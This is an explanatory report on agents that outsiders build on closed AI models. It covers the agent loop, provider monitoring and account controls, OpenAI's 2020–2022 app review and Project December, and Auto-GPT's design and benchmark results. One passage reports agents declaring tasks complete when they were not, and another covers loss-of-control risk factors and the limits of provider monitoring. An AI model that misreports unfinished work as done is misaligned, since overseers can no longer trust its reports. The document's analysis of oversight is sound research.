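# Autonomous agents that outsiders build on closed AI models

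## What API access gives outsiders and what the provider keeps

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, taking actions such as searching the web, writing files or sending email. The companies that train the most capable models build their own agents, but their customers can build them too. The provider is the company that runs a model and sells access to it, and the operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent on that model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Those 30 are finished products, many from large companies. Other well-known agents, such as Auto-GPT in 2023 and OpenClaw in 2026, were started by individual programmers who had no part in making the models.

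### Models, keys and tokens

A trained language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to its input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, retrain it or remove its safety training without the developer's knowledge. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) uses "closed" for any model whose weights the developer does not release, which that year included the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some closed models have no outside users, so the ones that matter for agents are those whose developers sell access.

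Customers use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text to the model and get text back. When OpenAI (2020) opened its general-purpose API in June 2020, it gave three reasons for offering access this way instead of releasing the weights. Sales would pay for research, most customers could not afford to run such large models themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by narrowing or ending access, which nobody can do with a released copy.

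Each request carries an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to bill. The bill usually depends on the number of tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a short word. Auto-GPT was free to download, but its users needed a key from a paid OpenAI account. Belcic points out in *What is AutoGPT?* that they paid for both the text it sent and the text it got back. Each model also has a context window, which limits how much text it can take into account in one request.

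### One cycle of the agent loop

Suppose an office manager wants an agent to find and book a meeting room for six people on Thursday at two o'clock. She installs an agent framework, software that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it proposes. She gives the framework her API key and her office calendar login, then types her request.

The framework composes a request containing her instruction, standing text about how the agent should behave, and descriptions of two tools, one that searches for free rooms and one that books a room. Each description is only text, consisting of the tool's name, a sentence on its purpose, and a list of the details it needs. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the service places these descriptions among the model's instructions and bills them as input.

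The model's reply is a short structured record that names the search tool and specifies Thursday, 14:00 and six people. No tool has run yet. The framework reads the record, queries the calendar with the manager's login and finds two free rooms. It then sends a second request containing the whole first request, the model's reply and the two rooms, written out as text. The model returns a record that names the booking tool and the smaller room. The framework makes the booking and reports the confirmation in a third request. The model replies with an ordinary sentence telling the manager which room she has, and because this reply names no tool, the framework stops.

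This repeated cycle of proposal, execution and result is the agent loop. The booking took three requests to the model and two actions in the calendar, both performed by the manager's software. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The model receives a tool's description and the text the tool returns, but not its code, so it cannot check that the code did what the text reports. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a horoscope tool always returns the same sentence about befriending a baby otter, without looking anything up, and the model writes its answer from that sentence.

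Between requests, the framework can do whatever its author programs it to do. It can show the manager each proposed booking and wait for her approval, or book without it. It can stop after ten requests or run for a week. It can save notes to a file and paste them into next month's requests, which is what memory means in most agents. It can also start a new loop every morning without a person present. Much of what people call an agent's autonomy is due to a program writing the new messages that a person would write in a chatbot.

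Providers do run some tools themselves. If a customer turns them on, Anthropic searches the web, fetches pages and runs code on its own servers. Claude may use these tools for several rounds, up to a limit Anthropic sets, before the customer's program receives a response. But the vast majority of tool use on Anthropic's service involves tools that customers define and run. For a few common jobs, such as typing shell commands or controlling a desktop or browser, Anthropic publishes a standard tool description and trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with it, but the commands still run on a machine the customer chooses. The provider therefore has a large influence on how well a model can operate a computer.

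### Who decides what

| Decision | Who makes it | In the meeting-room agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Operator | Book a room for six on Thursday |
| Tools | Operator | Calendar search and booking; email, if she adds it |
| Credentials | Operator | The manager's own calendar login |
| Memory | Operator | A file of past bookings, or none |
| Number of steps | Operator | Stop after ten requests, or never |
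| Human approval | Operator | Confirm every booking, or none |
| Training and refusals | Provider | Whether the model will book under a false name |
| Filters | Provider | Which requests and replies a separate program blocks |
| Rate limits | Provider | How many requests she may send in a minute |
| Prices | Provider | What three requests cost |
| Accounts | Provider | Whether she gets a key and keeps it |
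| Availability | Provider | Which models she can choose from |

The providers describe the split in similar terms. OpenAI vets customers who want its specialised cybersecurity models, but warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that approval "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". It advises those customers to review each sensitive tool call before executing it, hold risky calls for a human and keep logs. When the customer's software runs the tools, only the customer can do these things. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems.

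The two halves of the table affect each other. A high price or a low rate limit shortens the loops an operator can run, and the operator writes most of the text the model uses to decide whether to comply or refuse.

A provider that keeps a model's weights also keeps controls that it would lose over each downloaded copy if it released them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls as monitoring use, limiting rates, detecting odd activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. According to the paper, other people can retrain a downloaded copy, disable its safety mechanisms, combine it with other models or embed it in an autonomous agent with tools. The last two need no download. The office manager needed only an API key to embed a closed model in an agent, but her agent, unlike one built on a downloaded copy,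 needs the provider's service at every step.

The operator controls much of what researchers count as dangerous about a deployed AI system. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists factors that raise or lower the risk of a deployment, including how long a chain of actions the model can take and which tools it has, from web browsing to robotic hardware. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the likelihood and severity of losing control of a system depend heavily on the importance of the processes it touches, the channels through which it can affect the world, and its authorisation to do things like run code or move money. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) separate such outside factors from the model's own capabilities and tendencies, and base their advice on the outside factors because researchers understand the internal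 ones too poorly. The outside factors matter more for agents because an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot, as Staufer and colleagues note, often does harm only when a person acts on its output.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* presents all its variables as things to adjust once testing has shown what a model can do. When a model is sold through an API, though, its developer adjusts some of them and thousands of customers adjust the rest. Danger may depend partly on the tools and autonomy that an operator gives a model, and the risk literature does not settle how much of that danger the developer controls. The framework from Stix and colleagues gives good reason to think that the operator's choices matter, but it does not show how much, because it includes no numerical estimate of risk.

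### What the provider can see

All the text of a request and its reply passes through the provider's computers. For the meeting-room agent, that means the instruction, the tool descriptions, the list of free rooms and the confirmation. Tool results can reveal more than the operator's own words. If the agent reads the manager's email and the framework pastes it into the next request, the provider receives the email. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Your data*. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company finds violations using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, human reviewers and reports from users and outsiders.

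Some business customers have an exemption called zero data retention, under which the provider automatically checks each request and then discards it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that checking requests one at a time may miss some serious risks that become visible only across several interactions, such as when an agent carries on after someone has told it to stop. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) makes the same point about misuse that people spread over many sessions and accounts, sometimes with credentials stolen from a legitimate business. Anthropic had already begun to keep 30 days of data, starting with its model Claude Fable 5.

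Many customers in regulated industries found that hard to accept. Each company is therefore introducing a system in which the customer can store the records and the provider's software searches them for patterns. OpenAI will learn what type of activity the software found but will not see the text. In Anthropic's version, warnings go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to look at the records. That protects confidential records and works well against a thief or a careless employee, but less well when the customer's own management wants the agent to misbehave.

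The provider does not see what the framework does between requests, however long the provider keeps its logs. If the booking pushed another team out of its room, the provider would find out only if the calendar reported this and the framework passed the report on. The displaced team has no account with the provider and may not appear anywhere in the logged text. A framework could also book ten rooms in response to one proposal and send back a single confirmation.

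The provider may not know who is giving the instructions. A product built on the API may have many thousands of users behind one key, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that developers attach an identifier for each user. A provider also does not see requests sent elsewhere. If a framework sends one step to Claude, the next to GPT and a third to an open model on the operator's own machine, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has the whole sequence unless the framework passes the earlier steps along.

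*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022), an early case for selling access to models instead of releasing their weights, argued that a provider could in theory monitor developers by reading the prompts. For example, it could notice a developer quietly widening the scope of a chatbot that the developer had promised to confine to mathematics. This reasoning holds for a chatbot because everything it does is text that passes through the API. But an agent also acts in a calendar, an inbox or a bank account, where the provider has only the agent framework's record of what happened.

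### Four brakes

A provider can restrain an agent through the model's responses, the terms of the contract, its control over the customer's account, and its decision whether to sell access to the model.

In a refusal, the model itself declines a request, as it was trained to do. This can stop an action before it happens, with no investigation or other effort by the provider at the time. But the model can assess only the text it receives, so a harmful plan is harder to recognize when someone splits it into ordinary-looking steps. A refusal also ends only one reply. Anthropic's interface reports "refusal" as one of several reasons why a reply stopped, and the operator's program determines what happens next. It might send a message to a human or make the same request in different words. Providers also use filters outside the model to block requests or replies. According to Anthropic, triggering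 a filter is not in itself a breach of the rules.

The usage policy is the part of the contract that sets out what customers may do with the model. It covers conduct that is never part of the model's input, including whatever an agent does through a connected system. However, the provider can enforce the policy only after someone notices a breach. The penalty is usually loss of service. Under OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, people who break or circumvent the rules may lose access, and Anthropic reserves the right to warn a customer, or to slow, limit, suspend or end the service.

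A provider can cut off an outsider's access by closing the account. *Safety checks* describes OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5, in which a classifier rates the risk of each request. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high range gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. Where the developer has supplied identifiers, OpenAI can block a single user rather than the whole organisation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, though this figure doesn't show how many of them ran agents. When an account closes, the agent's next request fails. The framework, tools, logins and saved memory remain on the operator's machine, so the effect depends on how easily the operator can get another key or switch to another model.

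A provider can guard against misuse by withholding a model before any outsider builds on it. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale but restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved partners, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Such restrictions do not depend on catching anyone, but they also deny the model to people with harmless uses for it, so providers soften them by selling access in tiers. OpenAI has two levels of access for cybersecurity work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and customers with Blue must apply separately for Red. Approval at either level covers a named person or service, a particular project and a particular model, but the customer still chooses the tools.

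## OpenAI's review of applications before launch, 2020 to 2022

From 2020 until October 2022, developers who wanted to release a product built on GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, had to describe the product to OpenAI and wait for permission. Reviewers considered how freely the product used the model and whether a person supervised it. Operators now mostly decide these things for themselves. When OpenAI approves a customer for its cybersecurity models today, it leaves the design of the software to the customer.

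### What the reviewers asked

OpenAI launched its API as a private beta, so developers had to apply for access. Each proposed application then had to pass a "mandatory production review" before going live, according to a description OpenAI added to its launch announcement in September 2020. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be.

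OpenAI called an application open-ended if it let people easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt they liked. An empty box that accepts any request is open-ended, unlike a tool that takes a product's name and returns a fifty-word description. OpenAI thought open-ended applications were especially prone to misuse and listed constraints that could make them safer. A developer could keep a human in the loop, restrict who used the application, filter its output, limit the length of inputs and replies, confine it to certain topics or monitor its use. OpenAI could end access because of weak guardrails alone.

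GPT-3 produced only text, so the human in the loop was usually someone who read the text before it reached its audience. But OpenAI had also considered software that acts on the text. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one reply quotes OpenAI's documentation on risk, which warned about systems connected to "physical actuators" such as motors, where unexpected output could injure someone or damage property.

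The review applied even to very small products. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for GPT-3 developers, OpenAI considered an application live once it served the model's output to more than five people, including the developer's own colleagues. A developer who exceeded that limit without approval could lose the API key immediately and without warning, and perhaps lose the account permanently.

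To get approval, developers filled in OpenAI's *Pre-Launch Review Request*. They described the application in no more than five lines and gave the maximum length of a user's input and of the model's reply. They linked to a video of the application at work, which had to show its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. They also described their safety measures, such as the rate limits, content filters, monitoring and "humans-in-the-loop" that OpenAI suggested. The company typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

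Reviewers worked mainly from what developers told and showed them, so they could catch a careless design more easily than a dishonest description. In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, someone apparently from the review team wrote that a high-level summary of the system should be enough, and that the team tried to give feedback with each refusal so that the developer could amend the product. OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that by March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform.

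### Tweets and the human check

OpenAI ruled out some products altogether. According to the changelog in its usage policies, the company "clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators" on February 26, 2021. The word "clarified" suggests that reviewers were already rejecting such products. Two weeks later, OpenAI added detailed requirements for individual types of application.

AI21, an Israeli company that sold access to its own language models, had a different rule for social media. Its *Responsible use*, in a copy from August 2024, forbids customers to post the model's output automatically on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. A customer may run a bot in a team's seven-person Slack channel, but may run a Twitter bot only if a human checks each tweet first. A customer service bot may talk to any number of people if it talks to each separately.

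This rule limits autonomy directly. It doesn't restrict the bot's subject or purpose, but a person must approve each tweet before it is posted. AI21 let customers who followed its guidelines launch without further approval, though it reserved the right to suspend them if it believed they had broken the rules. It could not tell from a tweet's text whether a person had checked it, so it depended on customers' honesty or on complaints. OpenAI's review at least gave the company a chance to ask about the human check before launch.

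### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer in California, launched a chatbot website called Project December in the summer of 2020. He had no GPT-3 access of his own. According to Jason Fagone's *The Jessica Simulation* (2021), a feature in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, one of Rohrer's Twitter followers sent him a login for the private beta that he was not supposed to have.

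GPT-3 could only continue text, so Rohrer wrote software that turned the continuations into conversation. Each request contained a paragraph about a character, a sample of how the character talked, and the dialogue so far. GPT-3 wrote the character's next line but often went on to write the user's reply, so the software removed the extra text. The software also stopped the character from exactly repeating its own last line or the user's. When the dialogue outgrew the context window, the software dropped some of the history, so the character might forget the user's name.

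Users could talk to ready-made characters, such as a friendly companion called Samantha, or write their own. An account cost $5 and came with 1,000 credits. Rohrer told the podcast DevNews that 100 credits paid for about 100 replies from GPT-2, OpenAI's older model, but only about 16 from GPT-3. OpenAI also charged him for the long stretch of dialogue included in every request. To keep the cost within what a user had paid, he made each character "die" when its credits ran out.

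Project December already called a model repeatedly, as an agent framework does, but it had no tools, and a person typed between replies. OpenAI found it unacceptable because of the range of conversations it allowed. An answer in the forum thread *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?* rules out open-ended chatbots because people might become attached to them, misuse them, or rely on them for medical or legal advice.

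One user, Joshua Barbeau, created a character based on his fiancée, who had died in 2012, and talked to it through the night. Fagone's July 2021 article about him brought the site much attention, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days of the article, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), OpenAI raised concerns that users could train racist or overtly sexual chatbots. It told Rohrer to either dilute the project to prevent misuse or shut it down.

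Most of what is known about OpenAI's demands comes from Rohrer, because the company did not respond when the news site The Register asked for comment. He said in the DevNews interview, shortly before losing access, that OpenAI wanted him to monitor and record all conversations and flag some of them. He refused, calling this a gross violation of his users' privacy. By his account, OpenAI worried that a depressed user might ask the chatbot whether to commit suicide and it might say yes, or that someone might ask it whom to vote for. Rohrer took the first example more seriously than the second, but he thought adults should decide for themselves what to discuss with a machine.

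OpenAI then cut off Rohrer's access. On September 1, 2021, he posted a screenshot of an email from the company, which he called "Samantha's death sentence", and described OpenAI's staff as "unimaginative, uncurious people". Ten days later, Gadgets 360 (2021) reported, he urged developers to stop using the API. He alleged that OpenAI was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing any account where it found a match.

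Without GPT-3, Samantha ran on weaker models, which Futurism does not name. Rohrer's site already supported GPT-2, which it had offered from the start, and GPT-J, an openly released model from the research group EleutherAI. OpenAI could not withdraw either one, but neither matched GPT-3, and Rohrer eventually shut Samantha down.

OpenAI took away the part of Project December that Rohrer could not replace, but it needed about a year to do so, even though the website was public and ran on a borrowed login. The review could constrain only developers who applied for it, and OpenAI still had to find the others. Rohrer said that Project December had existed only by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

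### From approval to monitoring

On November 18, 2021, two months after cutting off Rohrer, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for API keys, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting at once. OpenAI (2021) gave progress on safeguards as the reason, citing models that followed instructions better, a free filter for harmful content, and more experience of monitoring for misuse. It still reviewed applications before they went live.

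OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output partly because it expected propaganda campaigns to use the model to write long misleading articles. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a pilot study found that these caps had little effect on policy violations. Over those first two years, the company came to think that short pieces of text that spread or boosted misleading content could be a greater risk.

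OpenAI had by then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. A developer is unlikely to mention either in an application form, and a user can do both with a product that looked harmless in its demonstration video. These cases are a good reason to monitor use after launch, but a weaker reason to end review, because OpenAI gives no figure for the applications that reviewers refused or improved. In March 2022 the company still listed use-case review, alongside token quotas and rate limits, as a way to keep track of how people used its models. It also wanted safety requirements that avoided "excessive friction" for developers.

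Developers needed approval to show a product to more than five people, and one of them recalled "long delays" in getting it, despite the two-day target. The rules could also change during development. In the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that OpenAI disallowed his team's application halfway through. He thought it made no sense to apply the same restrictions to a character in a game as to a chatbot that people might ask for facts. Another developer in the thread had more sympathy for the rules. His team had built a general-knowledge chatbot for its own use, without content filters, and it repeatedly told them that a racist word was not racist.

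OpenAI removed the remaining checks within about two weeks in the autumn of 2022, as the changelog records:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 18, 2021 | Developers no longer join a waiting list for a key |
| October 25, 2022 | Developers no longer wait for approval before launching |
| November 9, 2022 | Developers no longer register their applications |

After the October change, developers still had to submit a form to OpenAI before launching a product. The form, called *App Registration*, was shorter and included a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes. Developers could launch as soon as they had submitted it, if the product complied with OpenAI's policies and they sent OpenAI an identifier for each end user. OpenAI called the new system an "outcomes-based approach".

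Some developers found that the risk of refusal had only moved from before launch to after it, when OpenAI could block a product that already had customers. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a forum thread about the change, one developer welcomes the speed but worries about spending months on a product and learning only after release that he had misunderstood the rules.

OpenAI dropped registration fifteen days later and instead used automated and manual methods to look for violations. It expected this to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to the notice quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. This is plausible for spam and abusive text, which appear in the requests and replies that OpenAI can read. It is less convincing for checking that there is a human in the loop. A reviewer could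 ask a developer who would check the model's output before it was acted on, but scanning the output usually doesn't show whether anyone checked it.

Auto-GPT, the first widely used program for running GPT models as autonomous agents, appeared in March 2023, less than five months after registration ended. The old review might not have stopped it, because OpenAI had reviewed applications that served the model's output to more than five people, whereas Auto-GPT was free code that people downloaded and ran with their own keys. In the forum thread on the end of registration, experienced developers debated whether OpenAI's rules permitted products that relied on users' own keys, without reaching a definite answer.

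## Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT was a free program that repeatedly called GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to pursue a goal its user had typed in. Toran Bruce Richards, a games developer in Edinburgh, uploaded it to the code-sharing site GitHub on March 30, 2023. His company, Significant Gravitas, applied software techniques from video games to other fields, as Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023).

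Richards graduated in game development from Edinburgh Napier University in 2020, according to AI Engineer's *Toran Bruce Richards*. His early projects included a gravity simulator and a virtual-reality game. He later did simulation work for ecological organisations and defence contractors, then began connecting language models to ordinary software that could keep track of an objective, respond to feedback and act.

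His first stated aim was to make money. In a copy from April 9, 2023, the README (the introductory page that comes with a program's code) describes Auto-GPT as a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". The agent had its own Twitter account, Entrepreneur-GPT. The README also included a warning that the program might do badly in real business, and a request that anyone who found otherwise share their results. A slightly later README left out the business aim and described a program that would pursue "whatever goal you set".

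*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reported on April 13 that Auto-GPT had collected 44,000 stars, which GitHub users add to bookmark projects, in seven days. More than 50,000 people joined its community on the chat service Discord, according to OpenUK's *Toran Bruce Richards*. About three years after the project began, Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT* recorded 178,271 stars and 45,958 forks, which are copies that other people can modify. Stars show attention more than use, since anyone can add one without running the program. By mid-April 2023, Kahn was already using "AutoGPT" as the name of a whole category of software, which included BabyAGI, a simpler program organised around a task list.

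### The prompt

When a user first started Auto-GPT, it prompted them for the agent's name, its role and up to five goals. It saved the answers in a settings file, and the user could choose to reuse them the next time.

The framework put the name, role and goals at the top of a long prompt in ordinary English, followed by a list of constraints. One was that short-term memory held about 4,000 words, so the model should save important information to files at once. Another read, in full, "No user assistance".

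One early version of the prompt then listed sixteen commands. The model could search Google or open a web page to answer a question from it. It could read, write, extend, delete and search for files. It could ask for an evaluation of some code, improve it, write tests for it and run a Python file. Four commands managed helper agents, and one declared the task complete and shut the program down. Later versions added commands to copy a code repository, generate an image and send a tweet. They also listed commands for using the computer's shell, but only if the operator had enabled this.

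The prompt also instructed the model to criticise its own performance constantly and to finish in as few steps as possible, because "Every command has a cost". It ended with a template that the model's answer had to follow, written in JSON, a format that programs can read easily. Under "thoughts", the model had to give its main thought, its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of itself and a summary to speak to the user. Under "command", it had to name one command and supply the details that command needed.

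Yang, Yue and He (2023) tested the design in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*. In one example, they asked an Auto-GPT-style agent to buy a two-pack of pink hair towels for under $20 in a simulated shop. After a search returned a page of products, GPT-4's main thought was that it had found a matching item, and its plan was to click on the item, review the details and buy it. The experimenters had added a suggestion to go back to the search page, but the model wrote under "criticism" that this was unnecessary. Its command was "click", with the product's code.

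This format served the same purpose as the structured tool calls that providers now build into their services, but it depended on the model following written instructions. When GPT-4 returned faulty JSON, Auto-GPT removed stray characters and tried to read it again. If that failed, the program read only the text between the first and last curly brackets. As a last resort, it asked a GPT model to repair the faulty text.

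### Execution and memory

Once Auto-GPT had a readable command, it ran the command on the user's computer and put the result into the next request, along with a standing instruction to choose the next command.

A helper agent was a separate conversation with GPT-3.5, a cheaper and weaker model. The main agent gave the helper a name, a task and a prompt, and could send it further messages. GPT-3.5 also summarised long text, such as web pages and files, so that GPT-4 did not have to process all of it.

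The commands for writing and running Python files were much more powerful than the rest, because a model that can write and run programs can do most things the computer allows. The developers recommended using a virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps mistakes from affecting the real one) for tasks that needed high security. They also warned that plugins, add-ons written by other people, could run any code and might steal the user's API keys.

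Auto-GPT had two kinds of memory. The short-term memory was the recent history of the run, which the framework pasted into each request. The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of 8,192 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4*. The prompt, history and reply all had to fit in that window, so the framework had to leave out the oldest messages during long runs.

The long-term memory was meant to restore information that had been lost from the history. It used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a separate model computes from pieces of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to measure how similar two lists *a* and *b* are is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The framework stored pieces of text from the run with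 their embeddings. Before a new request, it computed an embedding for the current situation, found the stored pieces with the closest embeddings and added them to the request. An agent comparing headphones might get back a price it had read forty steps earlier.

The first versions stored these pieces with Pinecone, an online database company, and later ones defaulted to a file on the user's computer. Users could also load their own documents in advance, which were cut into overlapping chunks. Larger chunks gave the model more information each time but left less room for everything else.

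This "long-term" memory often did not outlast the run. Version 0.2.2 of Auto-GPT wiped it at every start unless the user had chosen a database called Redis and changed a setting. Searching memory by similarity can also miss what an agent needs. A search for text resembling the current step may find five earlier attempts at that step but not the one note explaining why they failed.

### Approval and continuous mode

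By default, Auto-GPT needed its user's consent before each action. It printed the model's thoughts and proposed command in the terminal, then waited. In the first versions, the user typed "NEXT COMMAND" to allow the action or "exit" to end the program.

In version 0.2.2, the user could type "y" to approve one command, "n" to stop, or a comment for the model to take into account. To avoid the tedium of approving every step, the user could also type "y -10" to approve ten commands in a row, nine of which the model had not yet proposed.

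Continuous mode removed approval altogether. The user only had to start Auto-GPT with the option `--continuous`, and the program then ran each command as soon as the model proposed it, until the model marked the task complete or the user pressed Ctrl+C. The README called this mode "potentially dangerous" and advised against it because the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise".

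OpenAI had no part in this decision because the approval step existed only in Auto-GPT's code. OpenAI's reviewers had once counted a human in the loop as a safeguard, but anyone could now remove it without asking or telling the company.

OpenAI decided who could use GPT-4, and in the spring of 2023 many account holders did not yet have access to it through the API. Microsoft, which also sold the model, required customers to apply for access, according to its *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service*. Auto-GPT's developers gave people without access a `--gpt3only` option, which ran everything on GPT-3.5. These users could combine it with continuous mode to run an unsupervised agent on the weaker model.

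The later manual for AutoGPT, as the project was by then spelled, describes more ways to restrain the agent. Users could cap the number of steps in continuous mode and disable individual commands. The program also confined the agent's files to a single folder unless the user changed this. LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building software on language models, included its own version of Auto-GPT, in which human feedback was optional and off by default.

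### What a run cost

In March 2023, OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023) listed the standard version of GPT-4 at $0.03 per thousand tokens of input and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output. Microsoft charged the same. If a run has *N* steps, and each step sends *P* tokens and gets back *R* tokens on average, it costs

*N* × (0.03 × *P* + 0.06 × *R*) / 1,000 dollars.

Suppose a run takes 50 steps, with requests averaging 4,000 tokens, or about half the context window, and replies averaging 500. The 200,000 input tokens cost $6.00 and the 25,000 output tokens cost $1.50, for a total of $7.50, or 15 cents a step. If each step instead fills the whole window, with 7,192 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the run costs about $13.80. Neither figure includes the cost of summaries by GPT-3.5, embeddings, helper agents or other companies' services.

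In the first case, four-fifths of the cost was for input, mostly instructions, commands and history that Auto-GPT had sent in earlier steps. A step cost the same whether or not it was useful. In continuous mode, an agent that took a 15-cent step every minute would cost $72 over an eight-hour night.

The README listed API costs of up to $20 for a full day of developing Auto-GPT and included an instruction to set spending limits with OpenAI. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk of such agents. He added that it was easy to imagine scenarios in which the agents would be difficult to control.

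### How well it worked

By the middle of April 2023, people had used Auto-GPT to research new products and prepare for podcasts, and several had used similar programs to write, test and debug software. Others had less success. The newsletter writer robotscooking later recalled in *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw* that the agents got stuck in loops, made up solutions or achieved nothing useful. These accounts don't establish how often the agents succeeded or failed, and people tend to post their most striking results.

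In June 2023, Yang and colleagues tested different models inside the same Auto-GPT-style loop. They used 50 shopping tasks from WebShop, a simulated store with more than a million products copied from Amazon, and 134 games from ALFWorld, which is played through text and set in a house. A WebShop task might be to buy a faux-leather storage box of a certain size for under $160, and the agent succeeded only if the product, its options and its price all matched. An ALFWorld task might be to heat a mug and put it on the countertop. For comparison, the researchers also tested older, specialised programs that had learned each kind of task from demonstrations.

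| What chose the actions | Shopping tasks completed correctly | Household games completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude (an early version) | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna (an openly released model) | 0% | 0% |
| Specialised program | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Yang and colleagues concluded that Auto-GPT had potential for practical use. Their results in household games support this better than their results in shopping tasks. GPT-4 succeeded in 65 games and the specialised program in 41, although GPT-4 was allowed fewer steps. In the shopping tasks, GPT-4 led by less than one task in 50. It made a purchase in 68% of the tasks, and about two-thirds of those purchases were wrong, which would be a poor record for an agent spending real money.

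With GPT-3.5, one of the weaker models, the experimenters counted 87% of the household games as completed but only 7.5% as successful. This suggests that the agent often declared a task finished when it was not, which would have misled anyone who read only its last message.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested Auto-GPT on questions about the real world. One co-author worked at AutoGPT. The test has 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer, each with one short correct answer. One question is how many patients enrolled in a certain acne trial, according to a US government website. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, Level 2 between five and ten, and Level 3 any number.

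| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

Auto-GPT answered 21 of the 146 easiest questions and one of the 245 at Level 2. It took slightly longer than people did. On Level 2 it did worse than GPT-4 with no tools, which could answer a few questions from what it had learned in training. The loop added time and expense on these questions and seems to have made the answers worse.

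### The model or the framework

Some of these failures came from GPT-4 and some from the software that Richards and his contributors wrote around it. Outsiders could quickly rewrite that software, but only OpenAI could improve GPT-4.

When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the same loop, success in the household games rose from 7.5% to 48.5%. The weaker models struggled when the instructions left out knowledge they needed, such as how to heat a mug. Vicuna could not produce replies in the required format, so the framework had nothing to execute.

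The framework also affected performance. The same experimenters got poor results when they only described each tool to the model, and much better ones when they added one to three examples of its use. Showing GPT-4 the specialised program's five top-ranked actions at each step raised its success rate in the shop from 24% to 32%, with no change to its weights. But the benefit depended on the model. In the household games, where the specialised program often suggested bad actions, GPT-4 mostly ignored them and did slightly better than before, while GPT-3.5 followed them and repeated itself, and its success rate fell from 7.5% to 3%.

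The GAIA scores also suggest that the framework limited GPT-4. At Level 1, GPT-4 with plugins did about twice as well as GPT-4 inside Auto-GPT. Part of that gap arose because a person picked suitable plugins for each question, and Mialon and colleagues warn that nobody could reproduce the plugin scores exactly. They suspected that Auto-GPT's prompt and API settings were holding GPT-4 back. At Level 3, GPT-4 scored zero even with hand-picked plugins, so a better framework might not have been enough.

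Auto-GPT lost context partly because of the size of the context window, which OpenAI set, and partly because of what Auto-GPT's code selected to put in it. The model produced the invented facts, though a framework can catch some of them by running a test or checking a source before accepting an answer.

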